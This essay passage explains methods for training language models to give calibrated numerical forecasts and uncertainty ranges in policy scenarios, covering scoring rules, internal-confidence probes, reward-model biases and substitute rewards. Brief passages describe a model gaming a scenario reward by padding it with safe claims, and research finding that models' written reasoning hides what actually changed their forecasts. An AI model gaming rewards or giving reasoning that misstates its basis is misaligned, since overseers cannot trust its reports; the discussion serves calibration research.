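Marking numerical forecasts as simply right or wrong works poorly, because a forecast of 7.2% is nearly right if unemployment reaches 7.3%. One solution is to divide the possible values into bins, have the model assign a probability to each, and reward it according to those probabilities. The ordinary Brier score ignores the order of the bins, so if unemployment ends up between 7% and 8%, it gives the same penalty for putting all the probability on 6% to 7% as for putting it all on 11% to 12%. The continuous ranked probability score takes the order into account and penalises the distant bin more. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) used both scores to train a model to predict how much faster a rewritten computer program would run, which a machine can measure immediately.

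Other methods let a model give single numbers and estimate the uncertainty from something else, such as how much repeated predictions vary. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) has a model make repeated predictions and rewards them as a group. After this training, the spread of the predictions matched the size of the actual errors more closely than after ordinary training. However, the coverage results for the paper's 90% ranges include a separate statistical correction, so they do not show that training alone made the ranges wide enough.

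*From Critic to Confidence* (Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues, 2026) estimates confidence using the critic, a part of the training system that learns to predict how much reward an answer will earn. Because the reward depended on the size of the numerical error, the critic learned to predict which estimates were reliable. On healthcare and finance tasks, its predictions indicated reliability better than the confidence the model stated in words. These predictions do not appear in the model's text, so a policy team would need software to display them.

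None of these three methods trains a model to write a range such as "between 4% and 12%" in a story. Developers could try the interval score as the reward, since it is also a proper scoring rule. They would need many quantities with known outcomes.

### Whether stated confidence reflects anything inside the model

A model could learn to write "about 60%" when a question looks difficult, without using any information about its own answer. Researchers test for this by training a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether the answer is right. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information the model could use when stating its confidence.

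Evidence from several models suggests that language models contain information about their own uncertainty, but that ordinary models express it badly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes both stated confidence and the probabilities of a model's words as "lossy projections of a richer internal state". *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compared a model before and after calibration training. The training mainly changed how the model turned an existing internal signal into words, which suggests that the model had learned more than a cautious tone.

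Trained confidence can still measure different things for different subjects. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that training models to predict their own accuracy raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73. Part of that rise may come from the method, because the untrained models stated their confidence in words while the trained ones used a probe. The signals behind the trained confidence varied with how closely a question resembled the training data. Confidence that is reliable for trivia may therefore rest on different, less reliable signals when the question is about automation in 2031.

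A model's written reasoning also doesn't fully show how it reached a forecast. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a model trained to forecast and found that probes of its internal activations were much better calibrated than its stated confidence. They then removed news articles from its prompt. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect, the forecast changed but the written reasoning did not. In a larger model from the same family, the forecast was mostly settled before the reasoning began. A policy team should therefore not treat a careful paragraph about uncertainty as proof that the stated confidence is sound.

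### Why scenarios are hard to train on

Every reward based on a scoring rule needs an outcome, and most scenarios never get one. If companies do not automate clerical work quickly, nobody will learn what unemployment would have been if they had. Even when a scenario's conditions do occur, the result may arrive five years later, after developers have replaced the model. Turtel's team had 7,076 training questions, whereas the British government's AI scenarios come in sets of five, three years apart.

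The figures in a scenario are also linked. Suppose a scenario gives ten 90% ranges, each with the right width. If their errors are independent, all ten will contain the true values only 35% of the time. If every error comes from the same assumption about automation, all ten could be right up to 90% of the time. A program that scores each range separately gives the same average score in both cases, so training on that score doesn't teach the model how the figures depend on one another.

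On a fixed question, a proper scoring rule gives a model its best expected score for stating its honest probability. But a model writing a scenario also chooses which figures to include, and it can choose easy ones. Under the combined reward, an honest claim with a 99% chance of being right scores about 0.98 on average, while one with a 70% chance scores 0.49. A model could therefore raise its average score by adding many safe claims, such as a forecast that unemployment will stay below 40%. Developers could prevent this by fixing the list of quantities in advance, much as Band's team set the reader's question separately from the text.

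Without outcomes, developers might use people's ratings instead. They often train a reward model to imitate these ratings and use its scores in reinforcement learning. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human raters marked down expressions of doubt but did not prefer added expressions of certainty to plain statements. Reward models had a similar bias. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that they also gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, whatever their quality.

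Reward models still tend to penalise expressions of uncertainty. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that they were 22.6% less accurate on average at recognising a correct answer when it contained one. A correction reduced this bias but still favoured unhedged wording when the answer was right. Most scenario figures, unlike the answers in that study, can't be checked, so a rater comparing "7.3%" with "4% to 12%" may prefer whichever reads better.

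### Scoring consistency

Developers could use substitutes for the missing outcomes. The easiest is to reward figures that agree with one another. A program can check that electricity demand equals its stated share of total energy demand, or that the stated probability of unemployment exceeding 8% is no higher than the probability of it exceeding 7%.

Consistency seems to accompany good forecasting. Chandak and colleagues cite *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) as showing a strong correlation between the two. On questions reaching as far as 2028, their model improved by 44% on one measure of consistency and 19% on another. But they rewarded it for accurate forecasts, not for consistency, so these gains don't show that rewarding consistency would improve forecasts.

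Such a reward could easily make false precision worse. The earlier figure of 411,680 clerks retraining would pass, because its arithmetic is correct even though the enrolment rate behind it is a guess. Ranges are harder to reconcile than single values, so training might push a model toward exact figures because they pass most easily. Consistency would work better as a requirement for every draft than as the main reward.

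### Scoring agreement with experts

Another substitute is to compare the model's ranges with those of specialists. This at least brings in knowledge from outside the model, but scoring against the specialists' average can reward a range that none of them supports. If half the specialists expect unemployment of 4% to 6% and the other half expect 10% to 12%, averaging the endpoints gives 7% to 9%, and a model that gave that range would get the top score.

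A better method would be to ask the model for a full probability distribution and score it, with a proper scoring rule, against the best estimate of one specialist picked at random. Over many questions, the model would score best by reproducing the spread of opinion, including the gap in the middle. However, it would then be predicting specialists' estimates rather than unemployment. If the specialists were as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's surveys, training would reward the model for copying their overconfidence.

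### Scoring scenarios about the past

Developers could also have a model write scenarios about past years and score them against what happened. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) already replays past events for forecasting, withholding the outcomes and the market's probabilities from the model. But withholding documents does not erase what a model learned in pretraining. A current model asked to imagine 2020 from the viewpoint of 2018 might include a pandemic because its training data described one, which would inflate its score. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) therefore recommends testing on questions that were still open during training.

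Training only on events from after the model's pretraining ended would reduce the problem, but that period is short, and policy scenarios extend years ahead. The questions themselves can also contain clues. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak's team had selected contained the answer, and training on uncorrected questions made their model worse at forecasting.

Scoring whole scenarios against what happened would also penalise good scenario work. Shell's set of scenarios from before the 1973 embargo was useful because it covered both restricted oil supply and continued growth. Scoring them after the embargo would have rewarded the restricted-supply scenarios and penalised the growth scenario. A model trained this way would learn to write several versions of the most likely future.

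A narrower test avoids that. Developers could give the model the conditions that actually occurred, such as a certain rise in oil prices, and ask for a 90% range for one consequence, such as unemployment a year later. They would score only the range, not the choice of story. This comes closest of the substitutes to testing a scenario's derived figures against real outcomes. It would still reward a model for learning that two things tend to happen together when neither causes the other, and few past episodes resemble rapid automation of clerical work.
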